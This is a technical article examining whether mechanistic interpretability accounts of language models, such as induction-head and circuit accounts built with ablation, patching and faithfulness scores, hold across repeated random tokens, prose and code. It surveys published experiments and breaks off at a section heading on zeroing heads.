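# Do mechanistic accounts of language models hold across kinds of text? Repetition, prose and code

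## What a mechanistic account claims, and what it means for it to hold on a kind of text

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Researchers today mostly apply it to language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. A mechanistic account of a language model is a description of which internal parts produce some behaviour and what each part does.

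Researchers nearly always fit such an account to a narrow set of inputs, such as a string of random tokens repeated twice, or sentences built from a template with the names swapped. The model also runs on encyclopaedia articles, novels, Python files and other text. A "text regime" is a kind of text with its own statistics, and an account fitted to one regime may not be true of the model on another.

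### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write out the computation in a few equations. The model first swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding vector. Every layer then updates the vector at each position by addition:

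new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running total at a position is called the residual stream.

Several attention heads run in parallel to produce the attention output. Each head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position up to and including the current one, scores how well each key matches the query, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Its output is the weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the "values". An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

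After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If "Mary" has a logit 2 higher than "John", the model gives "Mary" about 7.4 times the probability.

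The parts are separable because their outputs are added together. A researcher can replace one term in the sum and let the rest of the model run, though the change also affects later layers, which take the altered sum as input.

One small mechanistic account describes how two attention heads help a model complete a repeated name. In the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". One head records at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that record to attend to "urs" and make it more likely as the next token.

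### Circuits, ablation and patching

A model can be treated as a graph in which every head and MLP block is a node and every route from one node's output to another node's input is an edge. A circuit is a small subgraph thought to carry out a particular behaviour. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) count a circuit as a faithful explanation of a task if the model keeps its behaviour on the task's dataset when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

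Ablating a component means overwriting its output during a run. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over a set of reference inputs (mean ablation), or its value on a different input (resample ablation). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zero removes everything the component contributed, while a mean or resampled value removes only what varies across the reference inputs. If every reference input is a sentence whose next word is a name, mean ablation preserves the signal that a name comes next, so an account built with it won't explain how the model predicts that the next word is a name.

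Activation patching is related to ablation but more targeted, and resample ablation is one form of it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, "The Louvre is in", and saves the outputs of its MLP blocks. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the MLP output at one layer with the saved output from that layer, and repeats this for every layer. If the replacement raises the logit for "Paris" and lowers the logit for "Rome", that layer carries information about which landmark is in question. The choice of source prompt determines what the experiment can find. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the same procedure locates where the model stores the language of the prompt, but it doesn't reveal the components that handle landmarks,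 because both prompts name the same building.

Patching can also be done in two directions. Copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which are sufficient to restore it. The two can give different results. If either of two heads is sufficient, noising one changes nothing, so an experimenter who noises heads one at a time will miss both. If the output requires both heads, denoising only one restores nothing.

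Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching evidence applies only to the model's behaviour on the distribution of prompts used in the experiment.

### The faithfulness score

The standard summary of how well a circuit does is its faithfulness. In the form that Rai and colleagues use,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference (the right answer minus a chosen wrong one), G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the fully ablated model. Suppose m is 4 for the full model, −2 for the fully ablated model and 2.5 for the circuit. Then f = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, which means the circuit recovers three quarters of the difference in m between the fully ablated model and the full model.

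f can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when the circuit alone favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that this happens because the parts left out were, on balance, suppressing the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m, on a class of sentences that invite a wrong first reading. This is a bad fit, since the circuit's logit difference is more than three times the full model's. A score below 0 means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Rai and colleagues took a circuit found on sums such as "10 + 50 =" and tested it on prompts about which object is in which box, where it scored −0.17.

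Papers calculate "faithfulness" in different ways, so their scores are seldom directly comparable. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses the same fraction, with mean ablation as the baseline. The best-known circuit in the field is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its original score leaves out m(∅) and divides m(C) by m(G), which would give 0.625 instead of 0.75 on the numbers above. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, on which 0 is perfect.

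Faithfulness also tests only whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, not whether other parts of the model can produce it too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs it with completeness, which tests whether ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating the whole model. Some circuits in *Sparse Transformer* are faithful but not complete. A few neurons reproduce the prediction, but removing them leaves much of the target token's probability in place because redundant pathways support the same token.

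An account holds on a kind of text if the circuit alone preserves the behaviour there, removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, and each part still does the job the account assigns to it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks the related question of when a finding about one model extends to other models, and mentions in a footnote that prompts would add another axis of generalization.

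### How repeated tokens, prose and code differ for a predictor

The kind of text matters because different texts are best predicted in different ways. The extreme case is a string of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, where the meanings of the words don't help with prediction. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives the vocabulary of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, as 100,278 tokens. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from that vocabulary, the model will have an average loss of at least log₂(100,278), or about 16.6 bits, per token in the first half, however much it is trained. Each token in the second half matches the token at the same position in the first, so a model that copies can bring its loss there close to zero.

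English prose has far weaker structure, spread over much longer distances. Scheibner and colleagues measured how the correlation between characters changes with the distance between them. Strong correlations fade within 5 to 10 characters, but weak ones extend over thousands. The models' average loss per character also keeps falling as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. One explanation they consider is that the whole text shares something like a topic, which a model identifies more precisely as it sees more of the text. Loss per character is higher for poems than for web text or Wikipedia, and for poems the gain from further context seems to level off. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether such differences come from the texts themselves or from what the models saw during training.

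Source code is easier to predict than prose, and much of the reason is local repetition. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, trained the same kinds of language model on five programming languages and on English. With a small recurrent network, code required roughly 3.1 to 4.3 fewer bits per token than English. They also added a cache of the 5,000 most recent tokens to a simple model that uses only the last few tokens. The cache reduced the bits required per token by between 1.2 and 2.0 in code, but made predictions very slightly worse in English. Programmers invent names for each new file and reuse them often, so even a name that is rare elsewhere is likely to reappear within a few lines.

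Those predictors are old and weak, but the gap also appears with recent models. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) collected new text in July 2026 and used the predictions of 80 models to calculate how far each could compress it. Gemma-4-31B compresses English encyclopaedia text to 6.98% of its original size, Python to 4.15% and C++ to 3.16%. Indentation, which is easy to predict, may account for some of this difference, though Casalnuovo and colleagues still found a large difference after removing indentation and comments from their code. "Code" is also a loose label. The benchmark's code categories include Markdown, the format of most software documentation, which the same model compresses only to 7.86%, making it harder to predict than the encyclopaedia text.

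Much of the remaining uncertainty in code comes from the names. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) measures human-written Python at about 5.06 bits per token for a simple predictor, and about 0.95 once the names are normalised. The meaning of a name can help a model choose it, but the name has often already appeared in the file, sometimes far back. Dependencies in code follow the structure of the program, and *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) shows linked uses of a variable 1,099 and 1,486 tokens apart.

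An account fitted to repeated random tokens is therefore based only on how the model copies from a fixed distance when meaning can't help it predict the next token. The fitting data doesn't exercise any part of the model that weighs an earlier name against what would make sense at that point.

### An average depends on the mix of text

Suppose an account scores 0.95 on prose and 0.30 on code, and the denominator m(G) − m(∅) is on average the same for both. The overall score is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885 on a test set that is 90% prose, but 0.625 on an even mix, even though the model, the circuit and the ablation are identical. A reader who sees only the 0.885 is unlikely to guess that the account fails on code.

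The figure is even harder to interpret when the denominators differ. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* computes faithfulness as a ratio of two dataset averages, so each regime is weighted by its share of the data multiplied by its denominator, the full model's margin over the baseline. If that margin were three times as large on code, the even mix would give (0.95 + 3 × 0.30) / 4, or about 0.46. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging avoids this weighting and gives 0.625, but a prompt with a denominator near zero can produce an enormous ratio. Miller and colleagues computed faithfulness prompt by prompt for the IOI circuit and found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

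The same arithmetic can also produce a misleading finding. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes the usual procedure, in which researchers intervene on a component, average the change in some metric over a dataset, and conclude from a positive average that the component matters for the task. If half the dataset shows an effect of 0.4 and the other half shows none, the average is 0.2, and researchers would still conclude that the component matters, although this is false for half the inputs.

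The note's author had seen this twice. A feature found by a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few learned features) seemed important for IOI as a whole, but it was active only when the giver's name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The second case involved steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to shift its answers in some direction. The average answer shifted smoothly with the vector's strength, but a sizeable share of individual examples moved the opposite way.

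A commenter on the note objected that the weakness is familiar, since older methods such as Shapley values have it too. That is a fair point about novelty, but the problem remains. The author proposes reporting the variance along with the mean, and concedes that high variance has many possible causes and that pruning a dataset until the variance falls would look like searching for a desired result. When the regimes are known in advance, a simpler precaution is to score each one separately.

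### Three reasons an account can fail on new text

Suppose the account is scored separately on each kind of text and gets 0.95 on prose but 0.30 on code. The low score alone is consistent with three explanations. The first is a *change of mechanism*, where the model produces the behaviour in a different way on code. The second is an *incomplete account*, where the model uses the same mechanism on both, but the account omits a part of it because the prose never exercised that part. The third is a *change of measurement*, where the model works as it does on prose, but the metric, the baseline or the source of the ablated values behaves differently on code.

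A check that the model shows the behaviour on the new text comes before any of them. If the full model hardly beats the fully ablated one, there is no behaviour to explain, and f is mostly noise because its denominator is close to zero. For this reason, Rai and colleagues restrict each model to tasks on which it is reasonably accurate.

When an account seems to hold on one kind of text but not another, the easiest explanation to check is measurement, because the choice of metric alone can change how important a component appears. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and found that the last token of the subject stood out much more when the metric was probability than when it was logit difference (a ratio of 4.33 against 1.22). The problem is worse on predictable text, where the probability of the right answer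 is already near 1 and can barely rise. With two candidate answers, raising the logit difference from 1 to 2 lifts the probability of the right one from 0.73 to 0.88, while raising it from 5 to 6 lifts it only from 0.993 to 0.998. If probability is the metric, a component that adds 1 to the logit difference everywhere would look important on uncertain prose and almost irrelevant on predictable code.

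The source of the replacement values used in ablation can also change the result. Mean ablation keeps what the reference inputs share, so the information that the text is code survives if the averages come from code but is lost if they come from a mixture. Miller and colleagues varied such details of the method for the IOI circuit while keeping the text the same. The original paper had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the median well above 100%, and using resampled values gave lower scores than using means.

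They also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it carries only the position of each character. Although the program is the same in both cases, this connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, which leaves positions untouched because they are the same in every input.

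If a gap in results between kinds of text closes when the experimenter draws the ablation values from the kind of text being tested, or switches from probability to logit difference, that suggests a change in the measurement. A shift of similar size on the original prose when only the procedure changes also suggests this.

Narrow fitting data can easily produce an incomplete account. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that establish that the answer is a country, because both prompts call for one. An account built on such pairs would omit those components, and the omission would show only on text in which the kind of answer varied. Redundancy also causes omissions, since patching one component at a time can miss a second route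 to the same output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) defines a circuit as complete if it includes all the important paths that affect the output.

If the explanation is that the account is incomplete, the parts it already includes should still contribute to the behaviour on the new text. Ablating them there should damage the behaviour, and patching should show that they carry the same information as they did on the original text. A search on the new text should then find the missing part, and adding it to the account should raise the score on code without lowering the score on prose.

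If the model uses a different mechanism on the new text, ablating the old circuit there does little harm, and a circuit discovered on the new text works there but fails on the old text. Each circuit therefore has to be tested on both kinds of text. When only one circuit transfers, Rai and colleagues allow that one mechanism may contain the other, or that the two may be distinct and partly overlap. The first possibility is close to incompleteness. If a part omitted from the account produces most of the effect on the new text, whether to call the account incomplete or the mechanism new depends partly on how broadly the account was worded.

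Even these traces can mislead. Some models have backup heads, which are mostly inactive until an ablation disables the head that normally performs their function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so a component can matter even if ablating it has little effect. High scores on both regimes also don't prove that a single mechanism handles both. Rai and colleagues ran circuit discovery on an even mixture of sums and box prompts and got one circuit that scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuits found on each task alone failed on the other. Lists of components are weak evidence too, since two different lists may compute the same thing. The more direct test is to patch between prompts that differ in one respect, in each regime, and compare what information each component carries.

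## Copying repeated random tokens and copying meaningful text

Researchers define induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens but use them to explain how models handle ordinary text. Several groups have since checked how well a head's behavior on random tokens matches its role in ordinary text.

### How an induction head finds the next token

When the model has read the random string "kelp 7 ox rim" followed by "kelp 7 ox", the same pair of heads that completed "Dursley" predicts the next token, "rim".

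The earlier of the two heads, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it, so it has added information about "ox" to the vector at "rim".

At the last position, the induction head's query encodes the current token, "ox". Each key encodes the preceding token, which the earlier head recorded at that position, so only the key at "rim" matches. If that match scores 6 and the other six positions score 0, softmax gives "rim" a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 6), or about 0.985. Each value vector encodes the token at its own position, so the head's output is almost entirely "rim" and raises that token's logit. At the next step, the same procedure yields "kelp".

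The mechanism needs two layers because a head calculates each attention score from the vectors at the two positions being compared. The vector at "rim" contains no information about the preceding token until an earlier layer adds it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, both measured on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must do prefix matching, which means attending to tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token (or of the last few tokens). It must also copy, which means that its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens help distinguish an induction head from a head that simply promotes earlier words likely to fit soon, because no random token fits better than any other. On prose, the two heads would look much the same.

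This definition is clean but narrow. It identifies heads that can copy this way, but not how much of what they do on prose is copying. It also doesn't specify the mechanism that produces the attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to produce the same pattern, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it.

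### The 2022 argument for a wider role

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain more than literal copying. Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones, an improvement they called "in-context learning". They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They proposed, as a preliminary hypothesis, that induction heads account for most of this improvement in large models.

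The evidence came from 34 transformers at many points in their training. In every model with more than one layer, the in-context gain rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the right token gets, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models can't form induction heads, and their gain never rose much. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a key could mix in the previous token directly, the gain rose abruptly in one-layer models too, and the rise came earlier in deeper models.

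The strongest support came from ablations in small attention-only models, where almost all the in-context gain seemed to depend on the induction heads. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated their evidence that induction heads supply most of the gain there as "medium" and correlational. They also noted that some other ability might form in the same window and produce both changes.

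"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also examines meaningful text, using three heads from a 13-billion-parameter model that qualified as induction heads on random tokens. One copied repeated phrases literally. Another worked on a sentence repeated in English, French and German, attending to the word in an earlier version whose translation came next. The third was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pairing.

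These examples show that a head can score high on random tokens and still do quite different work on other text. The translating head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Three chosen heads are weak evidence of how much such heads contribute overall, and Olsson and colleagues offered them only as a plausibility argument.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" closely examines one passage of prose, the opening of a Harry Potter novel. While induction heads were forming, the model got better at predicting the later tokens of "Dursley", which recurs throughout the passage. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Repeated random tokens don't produce this error, because the second copy follows the same order as the first.

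### The simple account tested on web text

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test such an account in detail. The method treats the account as a list of activations that shouldn't matter, and the experimenter resample-ablates all of them to see whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood's researchers applied causal scrubbing to induction in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. They ran the model on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The researchers scored the model's predictions only after certain types of token, for which checking what followed the same token earlier generally helps predict what comes next. They counted these predictions whether or not induction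 gave the right answer in the particular passage.

On these examples the model's loss was 0.160. When both induction heads ran on an unrelated text instead, the loss rose to 0.213. An account of the heads has to explain this increase of 0.053, and its score is the share of the increase that disappears when the heads receive only the supposedly relevant information.

The simple account makes three claims, which match the steps of the example above:

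- The query depends only on the current token.
- The key depends only on the previous-token head, and on that head only for the token immediately before.
- The value depends only on the attended token itself.

Testing these claims separately restored 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference. Testing them together restored 35%, leaving the loss at about 0.194. The researchers weren't surprised. They had asked some of the 2022 paper's authors to guess the figure, and the guesses were roughly right.

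The claim about values was the most accurate, so these heads mostly copy the token they attend to. The larger errors concern what determines where they attend. Redwood's researchers then added to the account in stages.

| Version of the account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
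| Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also keeps the real attention of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats the copy-attending heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allows for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

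The first addition reflects the fact that many attention heads attend partly to their own position, which transforms each token's vector predictably before it reaches the second layer. Cutting off that path gives the induction heads an input that never occurs when the model runs normally.

The second addition lets the heads match on more than one token. After "Mrs. D" and "urs", the model can look for an earlier place where "D" and "urs" occurred in order, and give that match more weight than a match on "urs" alone.

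The next step raised the score to 91% by letting several first-layer heads run normally, but Redwood's researchers disliked it because it didn't explain what those heads contribute. Three of the heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy has the same content as the token itself, so attending to it should give the same output as attending to the current position. An account that made this much more definite claim scored 86%.

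The last addition deals with the previous-token head's irregular behaviour. In "I've", where the curly apostrophe is two tokens, the head at "ve" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". It also behaves differently after "a" and "an", and at full stops. The researchers used a crude rule to sort positions into typical and atypical, and required only that the replacement attention come from a position of the same type. With this change they reached 89%.

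These results suggest that the account was incomplete, not that the mechanism changed. It is harder to say how much of the shortfall comes from web text in particular, because Redwood didn't run the same series on random tokens. The answer probably differs among the additions. A first-layer head that attends to its own position will do so on random tokens too, so the simple account may have missed that path there as well. Matching on several tokens matters less there, because nearly every token in a random string drawn from a large vocabulary occurs once before the repeat, and matching one token or three usually finds the same earlier position. In an article, however, "the" may have occurred forty times with forty different words after it. An experiment on repeated random tokens therefore can't show whether the model uses the longer match, and the exceptions for apostrophes can't come up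 there.

A second test from Redwood gave similar results. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis reported replacing the attention patterns of heads in small two-layer models with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attends to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches (and otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and including two-token matches added 10 points. The 99% isn't directly comparable with the 79% for keys above, because Scherlis changed only one head's attention, while the scrubbing experiment also cut off every other input to the keys.

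The 89% figure is also limited because it comes from one tiny model without MLP blocks and from tokens chosen to suit induction. Redwood's researchers say the recovered share is lower when they score every token.

### Copying words instead of tokens

When the text is meaningful, larger models can also copy a word as a unit. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that do this in four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

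Their test checks whether a head helps predict the token after next, not just the next one. The word "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". In the corrupted prompt the first half is entirely different, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers take one head's output from the clean run at the last random token, just before "w", patch it into the corrupted run, and check whether "ax" becomes more likely after "w". If it does, the head was probably already carrying the whole word, because a head that only copied the next token would have helped predict "w" instead.

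The average rise over 1,024 names and phrases is the head's concept copying score. For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the rise in the next token's probability. A single head has a small effect. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, though this was about ten times the effect of the next strongest.

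The two rankings had little overlap. In a separate measurement of attention, heads with high token copying scores tended to attend to the token to be copied next, while heads with high concept copying scores tended to attend to the last token of the word to be copied next, where earlier work had found that models gather a word's meaning. In Llama-2-7b, these correlations were 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying, so neither is a strict rule, and some heads did both. Feucht and colleagues also checked whether concept heads were just copying several tokens at a time. When the sequence consisted of random tokens, the largest effect on the second token ahead was at most a third as large as with meaningful text.

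The ablation experiment is the most relevant one here, because it puts nonsense and English through the same procedure. Each prompt listed ten items and then asked for the list again, either unchanged or as translations, synonyms, antonyms or capitalised words. The researchers ranked the heads and mean-ablated the top ones, taking the averages from random documents in the Pile, a large mixed text collection. In Llama-2-7b:

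- Without the token-level heads, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens. Translation, synonyms and antonyms survived.
- Without the concept-level heads, translation, synonyms and antonyms suffered, while the model still copied nonsense.
- Copying English words survived either ablation.

Every task used the same procedure and replacement values, so a change in measurement is unlikely to explain the difference between nonsense and English. The model can copy English in two ways, either of which is enough, but it can copy nonsense in only one.

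The English result is therefore a case of redundancy. The token-level ablation alone would have looked like a change of mechanism.

Feucht and colleagues then removed 32 token-level heads from models and asked them to copy whole sentences. Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase. When given a sentence that started "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it left out "not without pleasure" and wrote "comments on his lines". When given a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list, Llama-3-8b rewrote it as a list comprehension, a compact form that does the same thing.

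A further experiment suggests why. The researchers took the output of concept-level heads while Llama-2-7b was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then translated the Spanish word into Chinese. The heads therefore seem to carry a meaning without a fixed wording, and the rest of the model determines the words. Without the token-level heads, the model is much less constrained to reproduce the original wording.

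The paraphrases are individual examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose the number 32 as a sweet spot, enough to produce the effect without stopping the model from copying altogether. The measured "English" results come from lists of words, with accuracy judged on each word's first token. They show that a model can copy meaningful words by two routes, but not how much each route contributes when a model reads an ordinary article.

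The separation is also less clean in some models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating the concept-level heads hurt nonsense copying as well. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating the token-level heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on far less text, 0.3 trillion tokens against at least 2 trillion for the others. The gap between the routes also narrowed in Llama-2-7b for single-token words, which makes sense if a word and a token are then nearly the same thing.

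Feucht and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, who argue that function vector heads, not token-level induction heads, are mainly responsible for learning a task from a few examples. Function vector heads carry information about which task to perform. Patching them between translation prompts changed the output language but kept the meaning, while patching concept-level heads changed the meaning but kept the language. Yin and Steinhardt's work weakens the wider 2022 hypothesis from Olsson and colleagues but doesn't settle it, because few-shot tasks are only one part of what Olsson and colleagues meant by in-context learning.

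### The same repetition after different prompts

Models also often repeat a phrase over and over without being asked to when they always pick the most likely next token (greedy decoding). Induction heads are a possible cause, since each repeat gives them more to copy. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) tests whether these loops come from the same process as copying that the prompt calls for.

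Mahaut and Franzon cut 16,000 sentences to their first 50 characters and had the model Pythia-1.4b continue them with greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations ended in a loop, and these became the "natural" prompts. For the comparison prompts, they presented each looping phrase twice with nothing before it, as an in-context example of repetition. Both prompts produced exactly the same output. This design keeps the repeated words the same and varies only the text before them, so the repeated text is language-like, not random, in both conditions.

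After a natural prompt, the model gave the repeated tokens high probability from the earliest cycles. After the in-context prompt, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply, and uncertainty dropped sharply after the second repetition. The way the prompts were chosen and built weakens this difference as evidence for two mechanisms. Mahaut and Franzon kept a natural prompt only if the model's own top choices formed a loop after it, so the phrase was bound to be likely there. The in-context prompt removed the text that led up to the phrase, which would make the phrase less likely under almost any mechanism.

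Mahaut and Franzon trained a small linear map that converts each attention head's output into scores over the vocabulary, then compared the score of the token that continues the loop with that of the strongest alternative. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions. After natural prompts, these heads became active late, and their activity rose sharply at the second cycle, when the context first contained two identical phrases. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop starts by some other means and then triggers in-context copying once there is something to copy.

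Other heads differed between the conditions. One head's contrast reached about 0.15 after natural prompts but was negative after in-context prompts, and another's reached a similar level only after in-context prompts. Many heads each promoted the loop slightly after natural prompts. After in-context prompts, most heads were close to neutral, and a few counteracted the loop, more strongly as it continued.

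Mahaut and Franzon decoded a prediction from each head's output but didn't ablate the heads to test whether the loops depended on them. The map was trained on ordinary text to predict the model's final output, so it may pick up information that a head carries but later layers ignore.

The third comparison used top-p sampling, which draws the next token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. With only a few cycles in the prompt, and p below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition in both conditions, but the repeated text changed. With more cycles in the prompt, the conditions separated. After in-context prompts the model kept reproducing the same phrase even at high p. After natural prompts it went on repeating, but the phrases varied more. (The paper's closing discussion describes the in-context case differently, as one where sampling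 changes the repeated tokens and keeps the pattern. That fits the small Pythia-70m better than the main results.)

I would put the most weight on this result if the section allowed only one, since confidence alone doesn't predict it.

 The natural loops had the higher probabilities early on, so if the conditions differed only in confidence, sampling should have disturbed them less.

Mahaut and Franzon list several limits. They studied a single architecture and only small and medium models, which repeat themselves more than large ones. The mechanisms may also converge in later cycles, when the model is confident in both conditions and the activity of the heads settles or fades. Pythia-70m relied on the same two heads in both conditions, and the results for Pythia-6.9b come from a smaller dataset and reduced numerical precision. All three models belong to the Pythia family, and Pythia-6.9b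 is the model in which Feucht and colleagues found the two copying routes hardest to separate. A family with more distinct routes might give different results.

### Which part of the account survives on prose

Ordinary text gives a model many chances to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training dataset of web text, have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. Many of these will be words like "the", which a model can predict without looking back, so the figure is only an upper bound on literal copying.

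Godey and Artzi also trained models with an extra output component that points at an earlier position and copies the token there. These models relied on fewer induction heads than standard models did, which suggests that the component had taken over part of the heads' function. Since the training text was ordinary web text, this is some evidence that literal copying is part of what induction heads do outside tests on repeated random tokens. The evidence is limited because the component also improved predictions of tokens that the models didn't copy.

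Heads therefore perform the same core operation on prose as on random tokens. They find an earlier place that resembles the current one and promote the token that followed it. The evidence is strongest for the copying step, since the attended token alone restored 90% of the effect in Redwood's small model. The way heads choose the earlier place is only partly the same, because on web text they use several preceding tokens and the output of several earlier heads.

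A model can copy meaningful text through concept-level heads as well as by token-by-token induction, so the claim that induction is its only way of copying fails. Feucht and colleagues' results don't show that the model stops using its token-level heads on English, because those heads can still copy the text on their own when the concept-level heads are missing. The model can't use the concept-level mechanism on random tokens, so an account fitted to them can be correct about every head it names and still miss that mechanism.

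## Attention heads that matter for code and not for encyclopaedia prose

An induction head is useful only where the text has something to copy. At most positions in an article it isn't useful, but its attention weights still have to sum to 1. Some heads might therefore matter for one kind of text and have almost no effect on another.

### How an attention head does nothing

A head can produce an output close to zero by putting its attention weight on a token whose value vector is very small. In many heads of trained models, that token is the first one in the text. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink.

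Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.05 and every other value vector has length 1. A head that puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token has an output of length at most 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.10. A head that puts all its attention on one later token has an output of length 1.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head dormant when it does this and active when it attends to relevant tokens and changes the prediction. The paper first studies the pattern in a one-layer, single-head transformer trained on artificial text drawn from a set of 64 characters. Each character usually depends only on the one before it, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, however, the next character copies the one before the trigger, so "at" is always followed by "a".

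The trained head attended to the preceding character at the three triggers and mostly to the first token elsewhere. Zeroing the head made predictions after the triggers worse than random guessing but did not affect other predictions. Zeroing the MLP block reduced those other predictions almost to chance, while copying stayed well above chance.

Guo and colleagues propose that the MLP block already predicts well at ordinary positions, and anything the head adds from earlier characters makes the prediction worse. Training therefore raises the attention score of the first token, which every later position can attend to, and shrinks its value vector. Each change reinforces the other, because a smaller value vector makes attention to the first token less harmful, and more attention to it makes any remaining value more harmful. When they replaced softmax with a function that allows all the attention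 weights to be zero, no sink formed in the toy model.

### Zeroing one head on GitHub and Wikipedia text

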